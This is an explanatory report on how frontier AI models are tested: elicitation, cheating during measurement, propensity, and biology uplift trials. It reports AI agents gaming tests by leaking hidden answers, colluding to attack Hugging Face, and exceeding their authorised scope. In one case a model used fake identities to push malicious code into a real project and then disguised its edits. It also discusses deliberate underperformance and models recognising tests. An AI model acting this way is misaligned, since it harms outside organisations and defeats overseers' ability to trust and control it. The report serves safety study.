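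Ten attempts each are too few to show a clear difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview. If they were equally good, the newer version would have had at least six of their nine combined successes about 18% of the time by chance. Cooling Tower, a simulated network that includes industrial equipment, provides better evidence that the newer version had improved. The newer version completed this network in three of ten attempts, while the earlier version never did. But the earlier version got stuck among the ordinary office computers, so its failure revealed little about whether it could attack the industrial equipment.

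Models generally got further on The Last Ones as they used more tokens. To check whether a model was still improving when it reached the limit, McFadyen and colleagues compared its score at the limit with its score at half the limit:

growth per tenfold increase = (score at limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

Suppose a model scores 50% with 50 million tokens and 53% with 100 million. Its score is growing by 3 / log₁₀(2), or about 10 percentage points, for every tenfold increase in tokens. If this continued, an attacker who could afford a billion tokens would get about 63%. McFadyen and colleagues treat growth below one point as a sign that the score has levelled off.

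By this measure, three of the five models they examined on The Last Ones were still improving at 100 million tokens, so the test hadn't reached their limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to have reached the limit of its ability, and the newer version of Mythos Preview levelled off at a high score. AISI had reported earlier that the first version of Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens. Even a score that has levelled off may rise again with better tools, as happened on ARC-AGI-3.

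### Further training

Unlike prompts, tools and extra computation, further training changes the model's weights, and it can bring out abilities that prompting misses. It is hard to check whether training has brought out all of them, since evaluators don't know in advance what a model can do.

Greenblatt and Roger (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, avoided this problem by training language models to perform certain tasks well only when the prompt contained a password. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. A few good demonstrations of a task were often enough to recover it. Training on one task sometimes also brought out other abilities, even ones hidden behind a different password.

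These results are encouraging for evaluators who have good demonstrations to train on, but Greenblatt and Roger warn that the method may be unreliable without them, for instance when the model is better at the task than the people demonstrating it. This is a serious limit for dangerous capability evaluations, because the abilities that worry evaluators most may be ones that few or no humans have.

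### The elicitation gap

The elicitation gap is the difference between what evaluators got out of a model and what a particular actor could get out of it:

elicitation gap = best score the actor could reach − score the evaluators obtained

Suppose evaluators get a model to complete 16 steps of a simulated attack. If a criminal group with better prompts could get it to complete 18, the gap for that group is two steps. If a state with its own hacking tools could get it to complete 27, the gap for the state is 11. The gap can also be negative, because evaluators who spent a million dollars on training the model further may get a higher score than a teenager with a laptop could.

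Evaluators know the score they obtained, but not how far it falls below the model's full ability. If a new tool raises the score, the gap has narrowed, but they still don't know how much of it is left. To put an upper limit on it, they have to assume that their methods would have brought out the ability if it existed, that the actor has no method that works much better, and that nobody will invent one during the period that matters. Evidence such as a score that stays flat across many different methods can support these assumptions but can't prove them. A model may also underperform deliberately, in which case a low score is weak evidence that it lacks the ability.

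*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) treats a developer's test result as a lower bound on what a model can do. It proposes that developers publish the test conditions along with the score, so that others can see what the developer did not try. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a review of how academic papers report model abilities, goes further, arguing that a claim about a model's ability that leaves out these conditions is only a claim about one test set-up.

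If a developer can't tell how much more outsiders could get out of a model than its own testers did, restricting access is a reasonable precaution. A developer that plans to publish the weights needs to do its most thorough testing before release.

### When a model cheats

Some scores are hard to interpret even when the evaluators have tried hard enough. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. The test had more than 100 programming tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

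METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a fault in the test or used a method that the task didn't allow. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its early submissions that revealed the secret tests its program had to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same harness. The time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts:

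| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | – |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. This is accurate if the model cheated because it couldn't do the task honestly, but it understates the model's ability if cheating was just quicker. Counting cheating as success can overstate that ability, because a model that finds the answer in a hidden file hasn't shown that it can do the task itself.

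Harding and Sharadin's procedure discards outputs that weren't directed at the task, which supports leaving these attempts out. But when METR left them out, it had no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval for the middle figure runs from 13 hours to more than a year of non-stop work. The remaining tasks may also have been unusual, since they were only the ones the model had attempted honestly.

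METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other test results that OpenAI had given it. The judgement may well be right, but it rests partly on OpenAI's own results because METR's test was inconclusive.

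How evaluators should treat a model that breaks into the scoring software also depends on the threat they are testing for. In a test of programming skill, the break-in avoids the task, but in a test of hacking skill it may be direct evidence of the dangerous ability, even if the evaluators intended a different target.

### How much effort is enough

Evaluators could always try another prompt or use more computation, so they need a reason to stop. In its guidelines for testing dangerous abilities, METR (2024) recommended first using the best-performing version of the model and its supporting software. Evaluators would then separate "spurious" failures, such as those caused by a faulty tool that they could easily fix, from failures with no obvious fix, which are more likely to reflect a real limit.

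Whether a failure is easy to fix depends on who is trying to fix it. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that evaluators match their effort to what the relevant attackers could realistically achieve with their resources. To imitate a novice, evaluators might try common jailbreaks and freely available tools. To imitate a well-funded group, they should also remove the model's refusals and train it further. To account for methods developed later, the Forum suggests leaving a safety buffer or giving the result an expiry date.

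Companies can promise to bring out a model's full ability without saying what that involves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies' safety policies, and quotes one company's promise to scale its elicitation to the resources of the attackers in its threat models. The paper gave the policy 75% on this point, noting that it listed several methods but could have said more about the resources it assumed attackers would have. An outsider therefore can't tell whether the company's testing matched the resources of a student or those of a foreign intelligence service.

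How many attempts are practical depends on the attacker. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking exercises. They thought this might be feasible for a well-resourced group searching public code for flaws on its own computers. That many attempts would deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on another company's network, where each failure could set off an alarm.

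### OpenAI's worst-case test of an open-weight model

In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Before the release, Wallace and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the larger one.

Wallace and colleagues first described an attacker with technical expertise, the ability to collect specialised data, and millions of dollars to spend on computation. This attacker could train an existing model much further but couldn't build one as good as gpt-oss from scratch. Acting as the attacker, they removed gpt-oss's refusals and tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They kept the resulting models private.

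They then compared these versions with OpenAI's o3, which the company had already placed below its High threshold in both areas, and with three open-weight models from other developers: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. If even the strengthened versions did worse than o3, OpenAI could argue that gpt-oss was below High too. The comparison with the open-weight models showed how much gpt-oss would add to what anyone could already download.

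Refusals had a large effect on the biology results. The version for release scored zero on one set of questions because it refused to answer them, while the strengthened version beat the human experts' baseline. The strengthened version was still well below expert level at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It did slightly better than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and worse on the other three. In tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average. It never did better than o3 at hacking, and no model completed any of the simulated networks without hints.

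Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability already available, but would not significantly advance the frontier. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that before the company released the model, its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and decided that the model had not reached High in either area, even after the extra training.

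The comparison with other open-weight models was cautious in one respect, because Wallace and colleagues gave only gpt-oss the extra training, which probably overstated its advantage. The conclusion that gpt-oss fell below High is less secure. They used fairly simple tools and small training datasets, and acknowledged that more elaborate software might have raised the scores. The argument also relies on o3 being safely below the threshold, but o3 was already close to it in biology. METR (2025), which reviewed OpenAI's methods, reported that o3 had beaten the expert baseline in three of four biology tests. The case for placing o3 below the threshold therefore depended heavily on the fourth, the protocol test.

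METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine, including correcting a version of the protocol test that had overstated scores and training the model on material that more closely resembled that test. METR found that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six of its most urgent recommendations. The one OpenAI hadn't finished was publishing clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it didn't share them or explain how it had chosen them.

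The review was narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and it didn't ask METR to judge whether releasing the weights was a good idea. The review also excluded attackers with more resources than the threat model assumed. METR gave the example of a biology start-up that extensively retrains the model for its own work and then publishes the new weights. Someone with far less money could download the improved model and build on it, so the assumed limit of a few million dollars would understate what that person could do.

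## Whether a capable model would act

Elicitation can show that a model could break into a company's network, but not whether it would do so without being asked. A model's propensity is how likely it is to do something in given circumstances. Willingness to help a criminal is one kind of propensity, though in that case the criminal supplies the intention. In the incidents of 2026, the models attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack.

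For any particular harm, ability and propensity can combine in four ways. Here the harm is an attack on an outside company's network:

| | Inclined to attack | Not inclined to attack |
|---|---|---|
| Able | Can cause harm without a malicious user | Causes harm if someone misuses it, or if a new setting changes its behaviour |
| Unable | Tries and fails, but may succeed with better tools | Causes no harm of this kind for now |

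Evaluators who record only successes can't distinguish an unable model that tries and fails from one that doesn't try. This matters to the developer because if a model tries and fails, the next, more capable model may try and succeed.

### When inability is enough

The chance that a model causes harm in a given run is a product of two numbers:

chance of harm = chance of an attempt × chance that an attempt succeeds

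If evaluators can show that the chance of a model succeeding at a harmful act is practically zero, the chance that it would try doesn't matter. In 2024, AISI published a template for this argument to help developers show that a system lacks offensive cyber capabilities.

Suppose a developer runs 100,000 long tasks a year and wants to expect no more than one successful attack per century. If at most one in 10 million attempted attacks would succeed, the developer meets this goal even if the model attempts an attack in every run. If 30% would succeed, the model must attempt one in no more than about one in 3 million runs. To show this with 95% confidence, the developer would need about 9 million runs without a single attempt. Those runs would cost about $1.5 billion at $168 each, the price of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's simulated network.

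Developers therefore have good reason to rely on a model's inability to do dangerous things for as long as they can. Once they can no longer show that a model lacks the ability, as OpenAI found with GPT-6 Astra in August 2026, they have to find out how it tends to behave, or contain it well enough that its behaviour matters less.

Even a finding of inability depends on one assumption about propensity, which is that the model tried to succeed in the test.

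### Why propensity is harder to measure

A single genuine success can prove that a model has an ability. Its propensity to misbehave is a rate, which can change with the wording of the instructions, the difficulty of the task or the length of the run. Evaluators measuring ability look for the conditions in which the model does best, but to estimate how often it misbehaves, they need conditions that resemble its future use, which they may not know in advance.

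Some of these conditions also take a long time to reproduce. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that Anthropic was worried about Claude Mythos Preview's behaviour in long runs on networked computers, and that such runs were hard to test thoroughly in a 24-hour review.

Evaluators may train a model to refuse less for a capability test, but this changes the tendency that a propensity test measures. To learn how the released model behaves, they have to test the version that customers will get.

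A model may also recognise that it is being tested. This could make it behave better because it thinks it is being watched, or worse because it thinks its actions have no real consequences. Hiding the test is difficult. In April 2026, AISI reported on an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in one of its sandboxes. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

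Evaluators can look for signs that a model recognises a test in the reasoning it writes before it acts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or rewarded. However, a model might recognise a test without writing about it.

### The Hugging Face incident

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing them on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report, most of the activity came from an internal research model that it never intended to release, and the rest from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block hacking in its products to measure the models' full ability.

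METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation.

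Nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. Each agent's instructions were to exploit its target through one particular flaw, and they warned that any other method would count as failure. But ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be exploited through the flaw provided. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. The agents expected the scoring system to check their records for cheating, but OpenAI hadn't set up such a check.

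In its first account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. A Hugging Face employee who helped write that company's analysis said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", Fortune (2026) reported. METR, however, found from the agents' written reasoning that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined in because they expected the attack to help the group cheat and were generally inclined to help other agents. OpenAI later concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop.

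These events are hard to turn into a rate. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, no more than 3.5% took part in the attack. But of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined. The agents also influenced each other. The share taking part was about 20% until one agent showed that the attack could get results, and then it rose rapidly. An evaluator testing agents one at a time could have missed this influence.

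METR judged that together, the agents reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even with much more time. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the others. A finding that one agent can't carry out an attack therefore doesn't show that a thousand cooperating agents can't.

METR's account has important limits. The investigators had about 1,300 very long records to read, so they delegated much of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They couldn't run the other, a research model that had carried out most of the attack. They also didn't investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

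### Incidents at Anthropic and AISI

Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during cyber evaluations, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports. Anthropic now counts four incidents, all in tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. The models ran without the cyber safeguards Anthropic puts on its released products.

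Unlike OpenAI's agents, these worked alone. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* reports that each was active for between 10 and 34 hours, and that no prompt specified which systems were in scope. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs and found three incidents, or about one in 47,000. That rate doesn't measure Claude's propensity to attack, because runs without a working internet connection couldn't have produced such an incident. After finding a fourth incident, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the company found no other case as severe.

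Since the instructions described a simulation, the incidents are weak evidence that Claude would knowingly attack a real organisation. They do show that it is unsafe to rely on a model believing it is in a test, because the belief may be false.

At AISI, the internet connection was intentional. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve cyber challenges on simulated networks, with the developers' filters switched off. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations:

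| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It used several invented identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

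Mythos 5 acted outside its task in 21% of runs, compared with 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the runs weren't independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions belonged to a single line of activity. AISI said it couldn't tell how likely such behaviour would be in other settings.

The instructions were partly to blame. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without exceeding its task. AISI also hadn't told the agents to avoid deceiving people or using the internet in this way, because such an instruction had previously seemed unnecessary. However, Mythos 5 also behaved like this in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI found mixed evidence about whether the agent understood that its actions were real.

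These incidents are part of a larger pattern. According to The Decoder, METR had documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. The cases show that the problem isn't confined to one company, but nobody can calculate a rate without knowing how many runs went well.

### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

AISI used lessons from earlier incidents to build a controlled test of whether GPT-6 Astra would carry out a supply-chain attack that was outside the scope of its task. A supply-chain attack hides malicious code in software that other people install. Before the model's release, AISI put it in a simulation with no connection to live systems and switched off the filters that block hacking.

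Help Net Security reports that Astra completed an attack of this kind in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. After AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets.

Astra often asked for permission before acting. It received an automatic reply to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. The two older models never asked, so an evaluator who counted requests for permission as a sign of good behaviour would have ranked Astra above them.

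Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that Astra proposed the unauthorised attack after receiving a summary of earlier failed attempts, so the 29.2% applies to that situation. It is useful to test a model at the point where it is most likely to break the rules, but most tasks never reach that point.

Completing an attack requires ability as well as inclination. Suppose Astra and Sol each attempted an attack in 40% of runs, but Astra's attempts succeeded 73% of the time and Sol's 16%. They would complete attacks in about 29% and 6% of runs, almost exactly the rates AISI found, despite being equally inclined to try. But AISI also saw Astra engage in a wider range of unsanctioned activities more often than the older models, which suggests that greater skill isn't the whole explanation. To separate ability from inclination, evaluators need to count attempts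 as well as successes.

OpenAI had obtained the opposite ranking in its own test, which it built after the Hugging Face incident. It gave models difficult or impossible tasks, without the safeguards used in its products, and checked whether they went beyond the authorised targets:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI: completed an out-of-scope attack | 0% | 6.3% | 29.2% |
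| OpenAI: exceeded the authorised targets | – | 48% | 0% |

Both results can be correct, because the tests put the models in different situations and counted different things. OpenAI presented its result as evidence that Astra was its best-aligned model. In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, the security company Socket criticised the launch announcement for leaving out the independent findings, although OpenAI included them in the system card. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a warning to the card that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

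AISI's main concern about its own result was that Astra might have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently because of them. From the transcripts and earlier incidents, AISI concluded only that Astra might attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation.

### Hacking tests and ordinary use

Critics can reasonably object that these agents had been told to hack. The software developer Simon Willison found the attacks on real targets in AISI's tests "entirely unsurprising", because AISI had provided open internet access and disabled the filters. AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. OpenAI says its product safeguards would have recognised the Hugging Face activity as unsafe, and METR thought the missing filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

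The objection is a good reason not to use any of these percentages as a forecast. Someone who asks for help with a holiday itinerary doesn't give the model an attacker's goal or leave it alone for days with an impossible task.

This objection is weaker against the finding that models will exceed limits they have understood. ExploitGym's instructions named the only permitted method, and AISI's revised instructions listed the only permitted systems. A request to attack one target doesn't explain why a model would attack another after noting that the second was off limits.

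Some of the best evidence comes from tasks unrelated to hacking. OpenAI's technical report traces the behaviour to May 2026. During a training run, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked documents that it couldn't open. It tried and failed to get internet access that OpenAI hadn't given it. A few days later, another agent needed a missing file of protein data. It searched for the file on Hugging Face using an access token that somebody else had accidentally exposed.

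These were training runs, not customers' projects, but customers also give agents tasks with missing files and broken links, often without realising it. A hacking test can alert developers to the risk that an agent will look for a way around such obstacles. Developers can then run everyday tasks with the product's safeguards on to measure how often agents do this and whether the safeguards stop them.

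### Harm before release

Testing a model at full ability is itself an unusually risky way to use it. Evaluators switch off safeguards, set difficult goals and let many copies run for a long time, and they may do this before they know what the model can do.

The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack would never have been released to the public, but the agents still obtained some of the company's internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. A policy that adds protection only before release would have added it too late.

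OpenAI had earlier warnings. On 27 June, a monitoring alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were communicating through an internal service, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of that service. It took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses it knew about and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. The attack began within days, and OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July, after Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion.

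OpenAI's rules did cover some risks that arise before release. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, reported that critics thought the models had already reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. The lower High level required protections against a model misbehaving in large-scale internal use, and the critics also asked why these hadn't worked. In February, OpenAI had argued that an earlier model didn't need these protections because it couldn't work independently for long periods, but the agents in July had worked for days.

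Evaluators run the test to learn how capable the model is, but they need to know that already to decide how tightly to contain the test. The safest approach is to assume the model has the highest ability it might plausibly have. AISI now recommends assuming that a capable model may try to act beyond its task, and limiting in advance what it could reach if it did. Evaluators can also look for such behaviour in a full simulation before giving a model access to anything real.

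### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 despite the model's Critical cyber ability, because it judged the safeguards sufficient. Before the end of the month, it had dropped its plan to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In internal tests, the new model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Punto Informatico linked the decision to the kind of behaviour AISI had seen in GPT-6 Astra, and to doubts about whether safeguards would be enough for future models.

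OpenAI's usual protections against misuse are less effective against this problem. Suppose an honest customer asks an agent to repair a program, and the agent changes somebody else's software without permission because that seems the quickest fix. A filter for malicious requests wouldn't flag this one. Restricting the model to trusted customers wouldn't help much, because the agent is exceeding the limits, not the customer. OpenAI would need to make the model more reliable, or monitor its actions and block those outside its scope.

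OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, despite its greater ability. By early December, it had been on the market for about two weeks, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte aştı*. AISI had found it much faster than GPT-6 Astra at solving Zero Energy. OpenAI said that it had launched the model with stricter safeguards on high-risk cyber help and required extra security checks for broader access. These measures limit what customers can get the model to do, but they don't show how reliably it stays within the limits customers set. OpenAI's published cyber thresholds don't cover this either, since they are defined by what a model can do and set no maximum rate at which it may exceed its instructions.

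## Whether a high score means that people can do more harm

In most threat models for biological weapons, the model helps a person who wants to cause harm. That person has to ask good questions, notice the model's mistakes and do what the model can't, such as buying equipment or handling live cells. Showing that a model can plan an experiment therefore doesn't show that a particular person could carry it out with the model's help.

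### Measuring uplift

Uplift is how much better people do a task with the model than with the tools they already have. To measure it, researchers give one group the model and another group only existing tools, such as a search engine:

uplift = success rate with the model − success rate with existing tools

Suppose 10 out of 100 people succeed with the model and 2 out of 100 succeed with a search engine. The uplift is the difference, 8 percentage points. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the first rate by the second, which gives an uplift ratio of 5. Ratios are easier to compare across tasks, but they don't show the starting rate. A rise from one success in a million to five in a million has a ratio of 5, which is higher than the ratio of 3 for a rise from 20% to 60%.

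If nobody succeeds with existing tools, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues would treat this as a warning that the model has given people a new ability. In a small trial, the people using existing tools could also have failed by chance.

They recommend a third condition in which the model does the task alone. If people with the model do no better than the model by itself, they may just be passing on its answers. If they do worse, they are not making full use of it.

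### How far each actor already is from causing harm

The same model can help one person a great deal and another not at all. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, explains this with a ladder and a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The ladder is everything the actor can use to reach it, including expertise, money, materials, staff and access. A model can add rungs by supplying information, writing code or solving problems. A higher gate means that the harm is harder to cause, but not necessarily more severe.

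Nuclear weapons require materials and equipment that are very hard to get. A model could explain uranium enrichment to a student, but the student would still have no uranium or centrifuges. A state with reactors and engineers already has most of what it needs, and help with designing its centrifuge plant might supply one of the things it lacks. Almost every step of a cyber attack is digital, so a model can carry out much of the attack by itself.

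Biology lies in between. In August 2026, researchers used AI models to design new bacteriophages, viruses that kill bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 designs, and 16 worked. CSIS points out that this took expert researchers, specially trained models and extensive laboratory work, so it is weak evidence about what a novice could do but stronger about what a well-equipped laboratory could do.

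A small improvement for someone who is almost able to cause serious harm can therefore matter more than a large one for someone who is far from able to. CSIS wants evaluators to compare what novices, experts, organisations and states can each do with and without a model. Novices are by far the easiest of these to recruit, and evaluators cannot run trials on secret weapons programmes.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

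Much of the concern about biology comes from the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio introduced in 2025. Its 322 questions cover laboratory problems, such as why an experiment failed and how to fix it, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Three dozen leading experts answered parts of the test and scored 22% on average. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of experts on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). By spring 2026, the latest models scored 55% to 61%, about as well as teams of top virologists.

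Strict scoring helps explain why experts scored only 22%. Each question has between four and ten statements, and a test-taker must select every correct one and no others. Suppose someone judges each statement in a six-statement question correctly 78% of the time. If the judgements are independent, that person gets the whole question right about 23% of the time (0.78^6). Someone who judges 91% of statements correctly gets about 57% of such questions right. A large difference in test scores can therefore come from a much smaller difference in how often people and models judge a single statement correctly.

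A revised version from July 2026 has 279 questions. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the company's new model, Beam, with 12 other models whose weights anyone can download. On the 107 questions without images, experts scored 21.1%, Beam 52% and the best model, GLM-5.2, 56.4%. These scores aren't directly comparable with those on the original test, because the questions have changed and the company left out the ones with images.

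On a related test about dangerous human pathogens, the weakest of the 13 models scored 48.3%, while the reference score for experts was 31%. Since all 13 models beat the expert score, a developer can't use "better than experts" to decide which of them need precautions.

### Novices at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested whether people could make use of this knowledge. They gave novices biology tasks that they could do on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. One group could use several models from mid-2025, while the other had only the internet. Some of the results were:

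| Task | Internet only | With models | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Designing DNA fragments | 16.7% | 77.8% | – |
| Long virology design task | 58.2% | 53.4% | – |

With the models' help, people with almost no experience of biology experiments outscored experts on two of these tests. The uplift ratio on the virology test was about 5.4. But only ten people took the written tests, alternating between working with and without the models.

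The models made no clear difference on the long design task, probably because Zhang and colleagues had given both groups the scientific paper describing the key method. A model helps people less when they can easily find the right document themselves.

Using models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, so they were right a little more than three times as often. Zhang and colleagues describe the overall effect as making novices 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the ratio of successes to failures with and without models.

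Models working alone often did better than novices using them. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2%, compared with 25.3% for novices using models. This suggests that uplift could grow even if the models don't improve, as people learn when to trust them.

### The laboratory trial

A written answer can't show whether someone could keep cells alive or avoid contaminating a sample. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of these practical skills. The non-profit Active Site put 153 novices in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Most participants were undergraduates, and half were studying a biological science, but none had more than two weeks of experience with the main techniques.

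Hong and colleagues randomly assigned participants to two groups. Both had the internet, and one also had the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off. Participants worked alone and without a protocol towards goals such as growing healthy cells. They had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

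The five tasks used a harmless virus to represent the main steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. Hong and colleagues had decided in advance to judge the trial mainly by how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. In the group with models, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) did so, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The uplift was therefore slightly negative, with a ratio of 0.79, but a difference of one person could easily be chance.

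The group with models did better on other measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they finished about six days earlier. This difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance, but met it among people who attended nearly every session. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

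### What the trial can rule out

Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the other group to complete the core tasks. Because so few people in either group did, the trial was unlikely to detect a moderate effect. If the models had doubled the odds of success, a trial with these completion rates would have found a significant difference only about 36% of the time. If the models had tripled the odds, it would still have missed the effect about a quarter of the time.

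After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of novices could do a task with the internet alone, that interval means that between about 15% and 52% could do it with the models. They put the chance of some benefit at 85.5%, but this analysis is weaker evidence than the main result because they hadn't planned it in advance.

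The trial does make a very large effect unlikely. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that "no significant difference" shouldn't count as evidence of safety, and that researchers should instead name the smallest effect that would worry them and show that the true effect is probably smaller. Their example is a fivefold increase, and the trial's upper limit of 2.62 is well below that. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* similarly concludes that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect".

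That conclusion covers only novices using mid-2025 models for these tasks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate, because better supporting software, more capable models or more skilled users could all produce more uplift. Participants also did the tasks separately rather than as parts of a whole project, and they worked in a laboratory that someone else had equipped.

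### Why the gains were smaller in the laboratory

On the virology test, access to models made novices more than five times as likely to answer correctly. In the laboratory, the best estimate was a 1.4-fold improvement. One possible reason for the gap is that laboratory work requires tacit skill, know-how that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which makes sense if they learned more from watching someone than from reading instructions.

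But tacit skill doesn't explain everything. Growing cells depends heavily on it, yet that task was easier than expected and showed the clearest benefit from the models. The models were less useful for assembling DNA, which required exact sequences and the right chemicals, and the models often got both wrong. SecureBio and RAND later analysed participants' conversations with the models and also found that the models often gave bad advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*.

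Which explanation is right matters to developers because it affects how much better models would help novices. A more knowledgeable model might not help them much if they failed because they lacked practice, but the next generation of models could help them much more if they failed because the models gave them wrong answers. Joe Torres, a co-author of the trial, told Hindustan Times that newer models seem less likely to invent plausible but wrong sequences.

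Participants may also have used the models badly. Four in ten never uploaded an image for a model to examine. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so encouraging heavier use might not have changed the result.

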